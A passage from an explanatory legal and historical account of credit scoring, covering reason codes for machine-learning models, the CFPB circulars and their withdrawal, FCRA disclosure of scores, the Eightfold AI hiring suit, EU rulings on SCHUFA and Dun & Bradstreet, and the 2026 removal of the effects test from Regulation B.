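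The commentary also covers lenders that combine scoring with judgment. If an applicant fails on the score, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the applicant passes but a loan officer refuses anyway, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. So if staff override the scorecard to refuse the applicant with 90 points, the lender cannot cite a low-scoring item from the card as a reason.

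### Reasons from a machine-learning model

Machine-learning models find patterns in the lender's data that a scorecard builder would not have specified, including combinations of answers that matter only together. Such a model may have hundreds of inputs and no table of points showing where an applicant fell short. Lenders therefore use attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs after the model has produced it.

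The best known rely on Shapley values, an idea from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort. Start with a comparison group and switch its answers to the applicant's, one item at a time, noting how much the score moves at each step. The movement credited to an item can depend on which items came before it, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. For *n* items, the share of item *i* is

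φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other items, |S| is the number of items in the set, and v(S) is the average score when the items in S have the applicant's answers and the rest keep the comparison group's.

On an ordinary scorecard the order makes no difference, because each item adds the same points whatever the others are. The formula reduces to the applicant's points on an item minus the group's average points on it. This difference is the gap shown in the table above. The commentary's two methods are therefore Shapley values with different comparison groups, though the Board did not use the term. On the four-item card, the choice of group changed how job and bank accounts ranked. A lender that runs the same calculation on a model with 400 inputs still has to make that choice, though it is usually less visible.

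Combinations add a new difficulty, because a fair way to divide the lost points between two factors can be a poor guide to what the applicant would gain by changing one of them. Suppose a model takes off 4 points for a new job alone, 6 for having only a savings account, and 20 for both together. If the job is counted first, it accounts for 4 of the 20 points and the savings account for 16. If the savings account is counted first, it accounts for 6 and the job for 14. Averaging the two orders gives 9 points for the job and 11 for the savings account, which add up to 20. But an applicant with both who opened a checking account would gain 16 points, and one who stayed in the job long enough would gain 14.

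An applicant can also get different reasons without any change in their circumstances. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review by university and industry contributors, warns that many explanation methods are inconsistent. Different models, different settings of one model, or the same model updated with new data can produce different explanations for the same consumer. One cause is correlation between inputs. Years in a job and years at an address tend to rise together, so a retrained model may shift weight from one to the other and predict about as well as before, but generate letters with different reasons. Rona-Tas's three standard techniques often disagreed about who was a good risk, so there is little basis for expecting them to agree more about why.

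The reasons can change even when the card and the applicant stay the same. If next year's applicants average 17 points on bank accounts instead of 20, comparison with all applicants gives a shortfall of 7 for bank accounts and 8 for the job, so the job becomes the first reason in the letter.

The review suggests that lenders can test explanations for stability, group correlated inputs and treat each group as one reason, or choose a model that people can read directly. It also reports that some leading scholars think opaque models are probably no more accurate than interpretable ones on the kind of tabular data lenders mostly use. If they are right, many lenders can avoid the problem by replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one.

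A common restriction on models is monotonicity, which means that more of an input always counts the same way. For instance, a longer time in a job might never lower the score. The restriction matters here because of the Board's sentence about "how or why". In *Higgins* the judge could expect an applicant to work out the direction alone, since hardly anyone would guess that a checking account counts against a borrower. That expectation is much less safe when the direction depends on the other answers, as it can with recent job changes and age. A letter that reads "length of employment" would then satisfy the commentary but might mislead the applicant about which direction would help. An essay published by the Federalist Society describes the restriction as essential to both interpretability and the legal requirements for lending models. Regulation B does not require it, but the teaching purpose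 makes little sense without something like it.

### The two circulars

Some lawyers concluded that the duty to give specific reasons was incompatible with AI-based credit decisions. Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, called the two "fundamentally irreconcilable". Knight argued that models might draw on thousands of data points, most of them collected without the consumer's knowledge, and that the average applicant would find an honest list of reasons incomprehensible. Knight proposed relaxing or dropping some of the requirements for AI-based decisions and adding limited transparency duties in their place, because lenders might otherwise give up tools that could reach people with thin credit files. Knight cited a study by LexisNexis, which sells such tools, in which 41 percent of people in underserved minority groups had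 no usable traditional score, against 24 percent of the general population, and 81 percent became scorable with the company's own model.

That figure supports using new data, which a lender can do without an opaque model. A plain scorecard could include an item for utility bills, and a letter could give it as a reason. The Federalist Society essay, which favors leaving lenders free to experiment, cites research finding that non-traditional information was the main reason a machine-learning model beat a conventional one.

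The CFPB took the opposite position from Knight in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which states that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. The duty applies to all credit decisions "regardless of the technology used to make them". A lender that cannot give accurate reasons because its model is too complex may not use the model, and not understanding the model is no defense. In a footnote, the Bureau wrote that attribution methods only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The Bureau didn't name an acceptable method or specify how close the approximation had to be.

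In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, issued in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were not the real ones. This had been the rule since April 1983, but by 2023 the range of possible reasons was far wider. American Express had once cut a customer's credit limit and explained that other people who used their cards where he shopped had poor repayment records. The CFPB wrote that when a lender cuts a credit line because of spending data, a general reason such as "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the letter would have to describe the behavior.

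This is closer to *Fischl* than to *Higgins*. The 2022 circular quotes *Fischl* on the purposes of the duty and does not mention *Higgins*, though a footnote repeats the sentence about "how or why" on which the *Higgins* decision depended. The two positions can just about be reconciled, because an applicant can run through the four possible answers under "type of bank accounts" in a few seconds, whereas "purchasing history" may cover thousands of transactions, and nobody could guess which of them counted.

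Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, for general reasons that did not address what either circular said about credit models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B, or the regulation's official interpretations, which had gone through public notice and comment. Those interpretations require the reasons to describe the factors actually scored, so a lender that sends applicants a plausible reason its model did not use is still breaking the rule the Board adopted in 1983.

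## Does the law reach the score, and the firm that builds it?

An American whom a lender turned down in 1995 could get the lender's reasons and, under the FCRA, see the credit bureau's file, but neither right covered the score. Even if the loan officer could see the score, the contract for bureau scores typically barred the lender from sharing it with the customer. Applicants did not gain a general right to see the score a lender had used against them until 2011. Which firms had duties over the score was a separate question, and courts are now considering it again for software that scores job applicants.

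### Was the score part of the file?

The 1970 Act required a bureau to disclose, on request, the "nature and substance of all information" in its files on a person, apart from medical information. When bureau scores came on the market in the late 1980s, the argument for disclosing them was simple. The Act defines a consumer report as any communication from a bureau that bears on someone's creditworthiness and that a lender expects to use in deciding on credit, and a score plainly fits that definition. It would also be strange if a bureau could sell a score to every lender but withhold it from the person it described.

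The definition of "file" also helped the bureaus. It covers what a bureau has "recorded and retained" about a person, and bureaus did not need to retain scores because they ran the model again whenever a lender ordered one. The same file produced many scores, so a bureau that had to disclose "the score" would first have to know which one. In *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*, St. John (2003), testifying for Fair Isaac, told the Senate Banking Committee that there were several versions of the FICO score, scores from the bureaus themselves and from other developers, and models for particular industries such as mortgages and telephones.

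The FTC, which published the official commentary on the Act, appears to have thought in 1990 that bureaus had to disclose scores, but to have changed its mind by early 1992. In 1996 Congress widened consumers' right to see their files from the "nature and substance" of the information to all of it, but excluded credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors relating to the consumer". The exclusion took effect in 1997, two years after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had started steering lenders to FICO scores for mortgages, the largest loans most people ever take out.

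### From secret to product

The Federal Trade Commission held a public workshop on scoring in July 1999. Jodie Bernstein, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said there that callers described a black box where somebody put information in and a score came out (transcript, *The Consumer and Credit Scoring*, 1999). They also wanted to know how to raise their scores, but Bernstein did not expect the workshop to produce a list.

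Peter McCorkell of Fair, Isaac explained why the company could not promise anyone a given number of points. A FICO score did not come from a single scorecard like the invented one. The system first separated people with serious delinquencies, roughly 15 percent of the population, from everyone else. It then sorted people by how many accounts they had, how old their files were and how recently they had opened new accounts. Each group had its own card. A score of 700 meant the same risk on every card, but the cards used different information or weighed it differently. Opening an account might therefore move a person to another card and change the points for every other item. Files also changed daily as lenders reported, and old delinquencies counted for less as they aged. McCorkell said he could work out what closing an account would do to a score if nothing else changed, but "something else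 will always change".

That is a good reason not to promise anyone twelve points, but it doesn't justify withholding the score. McCorkell had in effect conceded that the calculation was possible, and in May 2002 Fair Isaac began offering it. Customers who bought a score and its explanation got free use of a simulator, which used their credit data to estimate how the score would change if they paid every bill on time for a month or went bankrupt.

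By then people could buy their scores. In early 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing customers their FICO scores for free, but stopped under pressure from its credit data supplier. That June Fair Isaac published a list of the factors in the score. In September California enacted a law that, from July 2001, required bureaus to disclose scores on request and mortgage lenders to hand over the scores they used. Fair Isaac and Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, announced a joint service for consumers in January 2001 and opened it in March. By 2003 Fair Isaac was charging $12.95 for a score with the underlying credit report and an explanation.

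St. John presented all this as the company's response to growing public interest. St. John recalled that market research about five years earlier had predicted that efforts to educate consumers would fail because they did not care, but the people calling the FTC in 1999 evidently did. The timing suggests that California's bill also influenced the company, which published its factors while the bill was pending and opened its service four months before the law took effect.

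By 2003 few people still argued for keeping scores secret, and the dispute was over the terms of disclosure. Fair Isaac wanted people to get the scores that lenders actually used, with an explanation, because a bare number would confuse them. It had a commercial interest in this, since other firms were selling consumers scores that lenders rarely saw. The Consumer Federation of America was more concerned with accuracy. It had reported in 2002 that 29 percent of people had scores at least 50 points apart at different bureaus, enough to keep some of them from getting a good rate. Fair Isaac disputed the report in a rebuttal attached to its own testimony.

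The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of December 2003 gave each side something. It kept the 1996 exclusion, so the free annual report it created comes without a score. But a bureau must now sell people a score for a reasonable fee, along with the range of possible scores and up to four key factors behind it. The bureau can supply either a score that mortgage lenders widely use or one meant only to help people understand scoring, so the buyer may pay for a number that no lender uses. Mortgage lenders must disclose the score they used, free of charge. The Act also voided any contract term that stopped a lender or a bureau from disclosing a score.

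The Act defines a credit score narrowly. BankersOnline's *The Ins and Outs of Credit Scoring* told lenders in 2005 that the definition covers only scores based on credit history, which excludes an underwriting score that also considers the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. On that reading, the definition would also exclude the invented card, which has items for jobs and addresses, and people scored on the older type of custom card gained nothing from it.

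### Scores on the notice

These rights helped people who thought to ask and people who wanted a mortgage. But lenders were using scores to set prices as well as to refuse applicants. If a lender offers a car buyer a loan at 11 percent instead of 7 and the buyer accepts, Regulation B does not treat the offer as adverse action, so the buyer gets no notice and may never learn that a better rate existed.

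Congress dealt with this in 2003 by creating the risk-based pricing notice. A lender that relies on a consumer report and gives someone terms "materially less favorable" than a substantial proportion of its customers get must tell that person so. The duty is awkward to carry out because the lender must compare each borrower with the others. The Federal Reserve and the FTC published rules in January 2010 that took effect at the start of 2011, seven years after the Act.

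The rules let a lender decide who gets a pricing notice without comparing borrowers' terms. It can find the score that about 40 percent of its borrowers exceed and send the notice to everyone below it. If that score is 720, a borrower with 715 gets a notice even if one with 725 pays the same rate. A lender can instead give every applicant a notice that includes the applicant's score. The ordinary pricing notice did not at first have to include the score, so a lender could either warn some customers that their credit report had led to worse terms or tell every customer their score.

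The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 removed most of that choice. Since July 21, 2011, a lender that uses a credit score in refusing credit, or in setting terms that call for a pricing notice, has had to print that score on the notice, along with its range, date, source and key factors. The applicant gets this free and without asking. By then all three bureaus had been selling FICO scores to lenders for twenty years.

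### What the states could still do

California could pass its score law in 2000 because Congress had not yet prohibited state laws on that subject. The 1970 Act overrode only state laws that conflicted with it. In 1996 Congress barred states from legislating at all on certain subjects, including adverse action notices based on credit reports, the time a bureau has to resolve a dispute, how long old debts stay on a report, and most duties of the firms that supply the data. It exempted a few existing state laws by name.

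Lenders and bureaus argued that a national credit market needs one set of rules, since a bureau cannot easily keep files differently for each state. Consumer groups answered that the states usually acted first. Several had given their residents free annual reports before Congress did, and California had given consumers access to their credit scores. The 1996 bar on certain state rules was due to lapse on January 1, 2004, which gave consumer groups bargaining power because the industry badly wanted a permanent bar. The industry got one in the 2003 Act, and the new federal rights were largely a concession in return.

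Congress also added the disclosure of credit scores to the list of subjects closed to state law, but exempted the California and Colorado laws as they stood on the day of enactment. California could not strengthen its law, and other states could not copy it. States could still regulate how insurers use credit-based scores.

In 2003 this was a good deal for people in most states, who got a federal right much like California's. But it later meant that no state could require refusal letters to show the score. Anyone who wanted that had to persuade Congress, which didn't require it until 2010.

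### The firm that designs the model

All these duties fall on bureaus and lenders, and Fair Isaac is neither. The FCRA defines a consumer reporting agency as a firm that, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. According to St. John, Fair Isaac builds its models from anonymous credit report data and the bureaus run them, so the company doesn't need to know that an applicant exists. Writing the formula is arguably a way of evaluating people, but the Act also requires furnishing reports on them, which Fair Isaac doesn't do.

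ECOA also doesn't cover the firm that builds the score. The statute binds creditors, and Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions. A firm whose formula thousands of lenders use has more influence over who gets credit than any one bank does, but it doesn't take part in individual decisions.

Congress wrote this gap into the 2003 Act. A bureau that sells a score developed by another firm does not have to explain the score beyond its key factors or handle a dispute about it. It must give the consumer the developer's name and contact details. Consumers can dispute a wrong entry in their file, but if the file is correct and they think the formula treats it unreasonably, they can only write to the developer, such as Fair Isaac, and the Act does not require it to answer.

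The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar view of Fannie Mae in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae licenses software that lenders use to check whether a loan is eligible for Fannie Mae to buy. The Zabriskies had sold a house for less than they owed on it, and the software treated the sale as a foreclosure, which made it harder for them to get a new mortgage. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders assembled and evaluated the couple's information and Fannie Mae only supplied the tool they used.

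In Fair Isaac's case the gap is narrower than it sounds. The model runs inside a credit bureau, which has the usual legal duties over the data, and the lender that buys the score must give reasons to applicants it refuses. Those duties also put pressure on Fair Isaac. Lenders need reasons for their refusal letters, and according to St. John, Fair Isaac has always supplied the top four with every score. It excludes factors that the law forbids in credit decisions, and it leaves age out of the FICO score. In 1999 McCorkell told the Federal Trade Commission workshop that the company had found in a research exercise that it could build a scorecard just for areas with many minority residents. He added that the Federal Reserve might want to talk to the company if it did so outside research.

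This pressure works only where the builder's customer has a duty it cannot meet without the builder's help. From 1977 lenders had to give applicants reasons for denying credit, and the scores they bought came with reasons. Nobody had to give consumers the score itself until 2001, and for a decade Fair Isaac did not offer it to them.

### The same question in hiring

The FCRA has always covered reports that employers use in hiring. Its definition of a consumer report includes information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The breadth was deliberate. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the Act, described a company whose dossiers on 45 million people recorded drinking, adultery and marital quarrels, mostly based on talks with neighbors.

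In October 2024 the CFPB applied the definition to software in Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for workers. Under the circular, a vendor that scores workers for employers could be a consumer reporting agency if it collects data on consumers to train the scoring algorithm, or if it generates the scores with data from anyone besides the employer that receives them. National Law Review's *AI and Other Decision-Making Tools* (2024) gave employers an example. A vendor that only summarizes a company's own sales figures is probably not covered, because the Act excludes reports limited to "transactions or experiences" between the person and the firm making the report. If the tool compares a salesperson with public data about other people, the vendor may be covered.

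The claim about training data was the more ambitious one. Fair Isaac also trains its models on bulk consumer data, and regulators have not treated it as a credit bureau for doing so. But its data is anonymous, and a bureau produces and delivers the score. A hiring vendor that trains a model, runs it on named applicants and sends employers the results does the work of both Fair Isaac and the bureau. The vendor's role in running the model looks like a firmer basis for coverage than the data it used for training.

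The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, about seven months after issuing it, along with its two circulars on reasons for refusing credit. The statute again did not change.

Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, took this argument to court in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) concerns Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and Starbucks. The software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold builds profiles from social media, location data and device activity, that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates, and that rejected applicants cannot see or correct the information behind their scores. If the scores are consumer reports, the plaintiffs need only show that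 Eightfold skipped the Act's procedures, not that the scores are biased.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover such software. It has also said publicly that its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) says the court must decide whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether the exclusion for transactions and experiences applies.

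*Zabriskie* is Eightfold's best precedent, and it binds the trial court. If Eightfold only makes a tool, the employers are evaluating their own applicants. But Fannie Mae's lenders entered credit reports they had obtained themselves, while the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold itself gathers outside data and draws on the profiles of more than a billion people. If they can prove that, Eightfold looks much more like a credit bureau.

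Other vendors have avoided coverage on grounds that seem unavailable to Eightfold. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019) the Second Circuit held that a vendor is not a consumer reporting agency unless it intends its reports to serve as consumer reports, and Thomson Reuters had forbidden customers to use its database for hiring. Eightfold sells its scores for hiring. In 2015 a California federal court rejected a claim over a LinkedIn feature that helped employers find people who had worked with a candidate. As Mintz (2015) summarized the ruling, employers used the searches to find people who might tell them something, and did not base hiring decisions on the results. That reasoning hardly fits a score that determines which applications a recruiter opens.

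TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argued that extending decades-old reporting law to developers is a job for legislators. The plaintiffs have a fair reply, since the statute's definition depends on what a firm does with information about people and never mentions credit files or computers. The objection is stronger against some of the consequences. The 1996 exclusion for "risk scores or predictors" is not limited to credit, so even if the plaintiffs win, Eightfold could probably leave the score out when an applicant asks for the file. The applicant would have to get it from the employer, which must provide a copy of a consumer report before rejecting someone because of it.

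Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open on October 1.

Discrimination law has reached a hiring vendor by a different path. The federal employment statutes bind employers and their agents, and in July 2024 a judge in the same court allowed applicants to sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, as the agent of the employers that use it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains the judge's concern that otherwise nobody might be liable for some intentional discrimination, because the employers using the software might not know about it. Epstein Becker Green takes the ruling to cover tools that score or rank applicants but not those that only apply an employer's own fixed criteria. ECOA's definition of a creditor does not mention agents,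 so the same argument would be harder to make against a firm that supplies scores to lenders.

### The European answer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU lenders and bureaus could easily get around this, because the bureau could say that it only calculated a score and the bank decided, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

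A bank refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the items it used and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority for the state of Hesse accepted this, and the applicant sued the authority.

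In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. The judge in *Workday* had a similar worry. A bureau in SCHUFA's position may now score people in this way only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

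The ruling moves responsibility from the bank to the credit bureau. SCHUFA held the personal data and calculated the score, so the ruling does not establish that a firm in Fair Isaac's position, which designs a formula for others to run, makes decisions about applicants. The GDPR binds those who process personal data or determine how and why others do so, and a designer that never handles applicants' data probably does neither. *SCHUFA* would be more useful against a vendor that runs its own model and sends out the scores, as the plaintiffs say Eightfold does.

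An Austrian case then raised the question of what the scoring firm has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles people to learn which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

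American rules have never required lenders to tell applicants what would have changed a decision. Under Regulation B, a lender could give "bank accounts" as a reason to the applicant with 74 points on the invented scorecard, without adding that a checking account would have reversed the decision. McCorkell's 1999 objection does not rule out requiring that explanation. Files change, so nobody can promise what an account opened next month will do to a score, but the explanation concerns a decision already made on data the firm has.

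Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court did not reject the claim outright, but it held that a firm cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. The firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

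## Can a neutral score be unlawful because of its effects?

An applicant who learns exactly how a lender calculated a score, as the Austrian court case requires, still can't tell whether the formula turns away one group more often than another, because that pattern shows up only across many applications. American discrimination law has a doctrine for it, which lending rules call the effects test and lawyers call disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender that applies one rule to everybody can still break the law if the rule burdens a protected group and the lender cannot justify it. Federal agencies interpreted ECOA this way for almost fifty years but reversed their position in 2026.

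### How the test works

Suppose a lender uses one scorecard and one cutoff for all applicants. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B, so group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's. The scorecard does not use race, and the staff follow it exactly.

A plaintiff must first identify the practice and show that it causes the gap. Federal employment agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and lawyers often borrow the figure for lending, though ECOA sets no threshold. The number of applicants also matters. With a thousand people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain an 18-point gap. With ten in each group, six approvals against four would give a similar ratio but prove almost nothing.

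The lender must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. This is usually easy for a scorecard, because lenders need to predict losses and a good scorecard does that. In its 2007 study of credit scoring, the Federal Reserve Board wrote that a model meeting Regulation B's conditions for soundness was likely to have a sufficient business reason for its items. Meeting those conditions is useful evidence even for a lender that doesn't score age.

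So the dispute is usually about alternatives. Suppose a statistician rebuilds the card from the same records with slightly different items. The new card would approve 590 people from group A and 480 from group B, with the same losses. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the lender makes 50 more loans. Under the effects test, the lender would struggle to defend the old card because the new one serves the lender's need just as well.

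Alternatives like this are plausible. Rona-Tas compared three standard techniques and found that equally accurate models can disagree about whom to approve. The case is harder if the new card raises losses by 1 percent. The old commentary on Regulation B excused a practice only if the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. "As well" favors the lender, but "reasonably" favors the applicant, and the Board never said how much extra loss a lender had to accept.

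The new card also approves ten fewer people from group A. Opponents of the doctrine object that a lender who picks the card for that reason has let race influence its lending. Defenders answer that the lender looks at group totals only when choosing between cards, and that each card gives every applicant the same points for the same answers.

### A doctrine in a footnote

ECOA doesn't mention effects. The idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose diploma and test requirements kept out Black workers without any proven connection to the jobs. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) it set out what each side has to prove and said workers could propose a test with less harmful effects.

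Congress was rewriting ECOA at about the same time. In its 1976 report, which the CFPB quotes, the Senate committee told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named both employment cases as guides. The House committee had taken a similar view in 1975, but neither committee put the idea into the bill.

The Federal Reserve Board took up the reports only in a footnote to its 1977 rules, which said that Congress "intended an 'effects test' concept" to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. The footnote imposed no requirement on lenders and cited no statutory text. The 1985 staff commentary was more detailed but still said only that the Act "may prohibit" a practice with discriminatory effects. Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft account, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if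 income at that level had a demonstrable relationship to repayment.

Lenders had less guidance on scorecards, which combine a dozen items, than on a single requirement such as an income minimum. After consulting the public in 1979 on how its rules applied to scoring, the Board proposed two interpretations, but neither gave lenders a way to measure a scorecard's effects. In a 1994 joint statement, the Justice Department, the Board, the FTC and several other agencies accepted that applicants could bring effects claims under ECOA, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* recounts. They also conceded that the law on such claims in lending was still developing, seventeen years after the footnote.

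### ZIP codes and missing evidence

In the 1970s, the applicant's address worried people more than any other item in credit scoring. Some card issuers gave points by ZIP code, and because American neighborhoods were heavily segregated, a ZIP code could be a close proxy for race. In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on what it called "credit card redlining", after the older practice of refusing mortgages in whole neighborhoods. The bill before it would have stopped lenders from judging card applicants by where they lived. Lenders wanted to keep an item that predicted repayment, while the bill's supporters thought it unfair to refuse people because their neighbors had not paid. Congress never added residence to ECOA's list of forbidden grounds, so anyone who objected to ZIP codes had to rely on the effects test.

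*Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* showed how hard that was. The plaintiff, a white woman living in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, had applied for an Amoco credit card. Amoco scored applications on 38 items, one of which rated the applicant's ZIP code by the company's past losses there. In 1979 the federal trial court allowed her to sue even though she did not belong to the group that the ZIP code ratings allegedly harmed. She lost at trial in 1980. She had evidence that the low-rated ZIP codes around Atlanta tended to be the Black ones, but she had not shown that rating ZIP codes led Amoco to refuse disproportionately many Black applicants.

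The court's distinction is real. A score is a sum of points, so one item changes the outcome only for people near the cutoff. If Amoco's scorecard had produced the invented figures above, and dropping the ZIP codes had raised group B's approvals from 420 to 425, the ZIP codes would explain very little of the gap of 180. If approvals had risen to 540, the ZIP codes would explain most of the gap.

But Cherry could hardly have made that calculation. She would have needed to know the race of Amoco's applicants, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race except on mortgage applications. The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but it also leaves the lender with no record of how its scorecard treats different groups, so a person who sues has no such record to demand.

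Regulators later tried to fill the gap by estimating race from surnames and addresses. The method starts from how common a surname is in each racial group and adjusts for the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* now dismisses this as "dodgy" statistics and cites criticism of its error rates for minorities. The method does make errors, and it would probably have guessed Cherry's race wrong. The obvious remedy is to collect data on applicants' race, but the law forbids this for most consumer loans.

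### The Federal Reserve's two studies

Congress ordered a study of the question in 2003. The Federal Reserve Board took an anonymous national sample of 301,536 credit files from TransUnion, one of the three big bureaus, and matched them to Social Security records, something no private plaintiff could have done. Those records hold birth dates, sex and, for most people, race. The Board had each file as of June 2003 and December 2004, so it could see who had fallen seriously behind on a debt in the eighteen months between.

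Average scores differed widely by race and age but were almost the same for men and women. On a scale where 50 is the median, Asians averaged 54.8, non-Hispanic whites 54.0, Hispanics 38.2 and Black people 25.6. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and people 62 or older averaged 68.1. When the Board adjusted for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood characteristics such as income, the Black-white gap shrank by more than half and the Hispanic-white gap by about three-quarters.

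Scores predicted repayment within every group, but not equally well. Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, and Asians and recent immigrants less often. The Board found that Black borrowers paid somewhat higher interest rates on car and instalment loans, which could make those loans harder to repay, but differences in loan terms explained almost none of the difference in repayment.

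The Board then looked for proxies, items that predict repayment only because they indicate race, sex or age. The invented example below shows how that can happen. It sorts a thousand borrowers from each group by whether they have ever borrowed from a finance company.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has borrowed from a finance company | 10 bad of 200 | 60 bad of 600 | 70 bad of 800 (8.8%) |
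| Has not | 40 bad of 800 | 40 bad of 400 | 80 bad of 1,200 (6.7%) |

Within each group, a finance company loan makes no difference, since 5 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B go bad with or without one. The loan only indicates which group a person probably belongs to. A model builder who saw only the last column would see the loan as a warning sign and take points off for it. If the builder estimated the weights from group A alone, the loan would get a weight of zero.

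The Board ran essentially this test. Its staff followed industry practice to build their own scoring model, using 19 of 312 candidate items across three scorecards. They then re-estimated the weights using people of a single race. The scores hardly changed from the original model's, and the Board concluded that none of the items was a substantial stand-in for race.

Age was different. When the staff estimated the weights within one age group, older people's scores rose and younger people's fell. This happened because the length of a credit history predicts repayment better among people of the same age than between people of different ages. A model built on all ages gives that length too little weight, so the model scores younger people slightly too high and older people, whom Congress protected in the age exception, slightly too low.

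In 2010 economists at the Board went beyond re-estimating the weights. Using the same data, they repeated the whole process, including the choice of items, as if everyone were of one race, sex or age. Average scores by race and sex still barely changed. The age effect remained, and they traced it to the average age of a person's accounts. They recommended keeping that item because the effect was small and the item was too useful to ban. They would have preferred to estimate the weights by age group, but thought scoring companies lacked the data.

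These studies do not clear credit scores of disparate impact in the legal sense. The 2010 paper uses that term to mean proxying, but a court applying the effects test would not. The court would start from the gap between average scores of 25.6 and 54.0. The lender would then have to justify the score, and the other side could look for a better one. In the 2007 study, the Board called its own measure "differential effect" and warned that it might not match the legal concept.

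Critics' main objection to scoring follows from this. Suppose people in one group have more late payments because their families have less savings to fall back on, partly as a result of past discrimination. A late payment predicts trouble in every group, so it keeps its weight when the Board re-estimates the model, and it passes the test. The group still ends up with lower scores. Re-estimating the model cannot settle whether that is unfair or simply an accurate record of unequal circumstances. The Board had no data on wealth, jobs or education, and acknowledged that it could not fully explain the remaining differences.

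The studies also leave out people who had no score, about a sixth of the sample for one of the commercial scores. The staff tested their own model because they could not examine the components of a commercial one. Its scores differed little from the commercial scores across groups, which is reassuring, but a lender's custom scorecard can include items, such as ZIP codes, that no bureau file contains.

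The evidence on alternatives is suggestive. The economists in 2010 removed items from the model one at a time, and almost no removal changed a racial group's average score by more than two points. It is therefore unlikely that any single item in a bureau score explains the gap between groups. But nobody searched for a model like the rebuilt card in the example, which gets a better ratio through many small changes, so one may still exist.

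### The reversal

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B and gave the public 32 days to comment. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Bureau adopted the proposal unchanged and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21.

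The regulation used to describe what Congress had intended, but it now states that "the Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The Bureau also deleted the staff's warning that applicants could challenge neutral items on a scorecard. A lender still may not deliberately use a neutral item as a stand-in for a protected trait such as race. For example, awarding points by ZIP code in order to have fewer Black customers remains illegal under the new rule.

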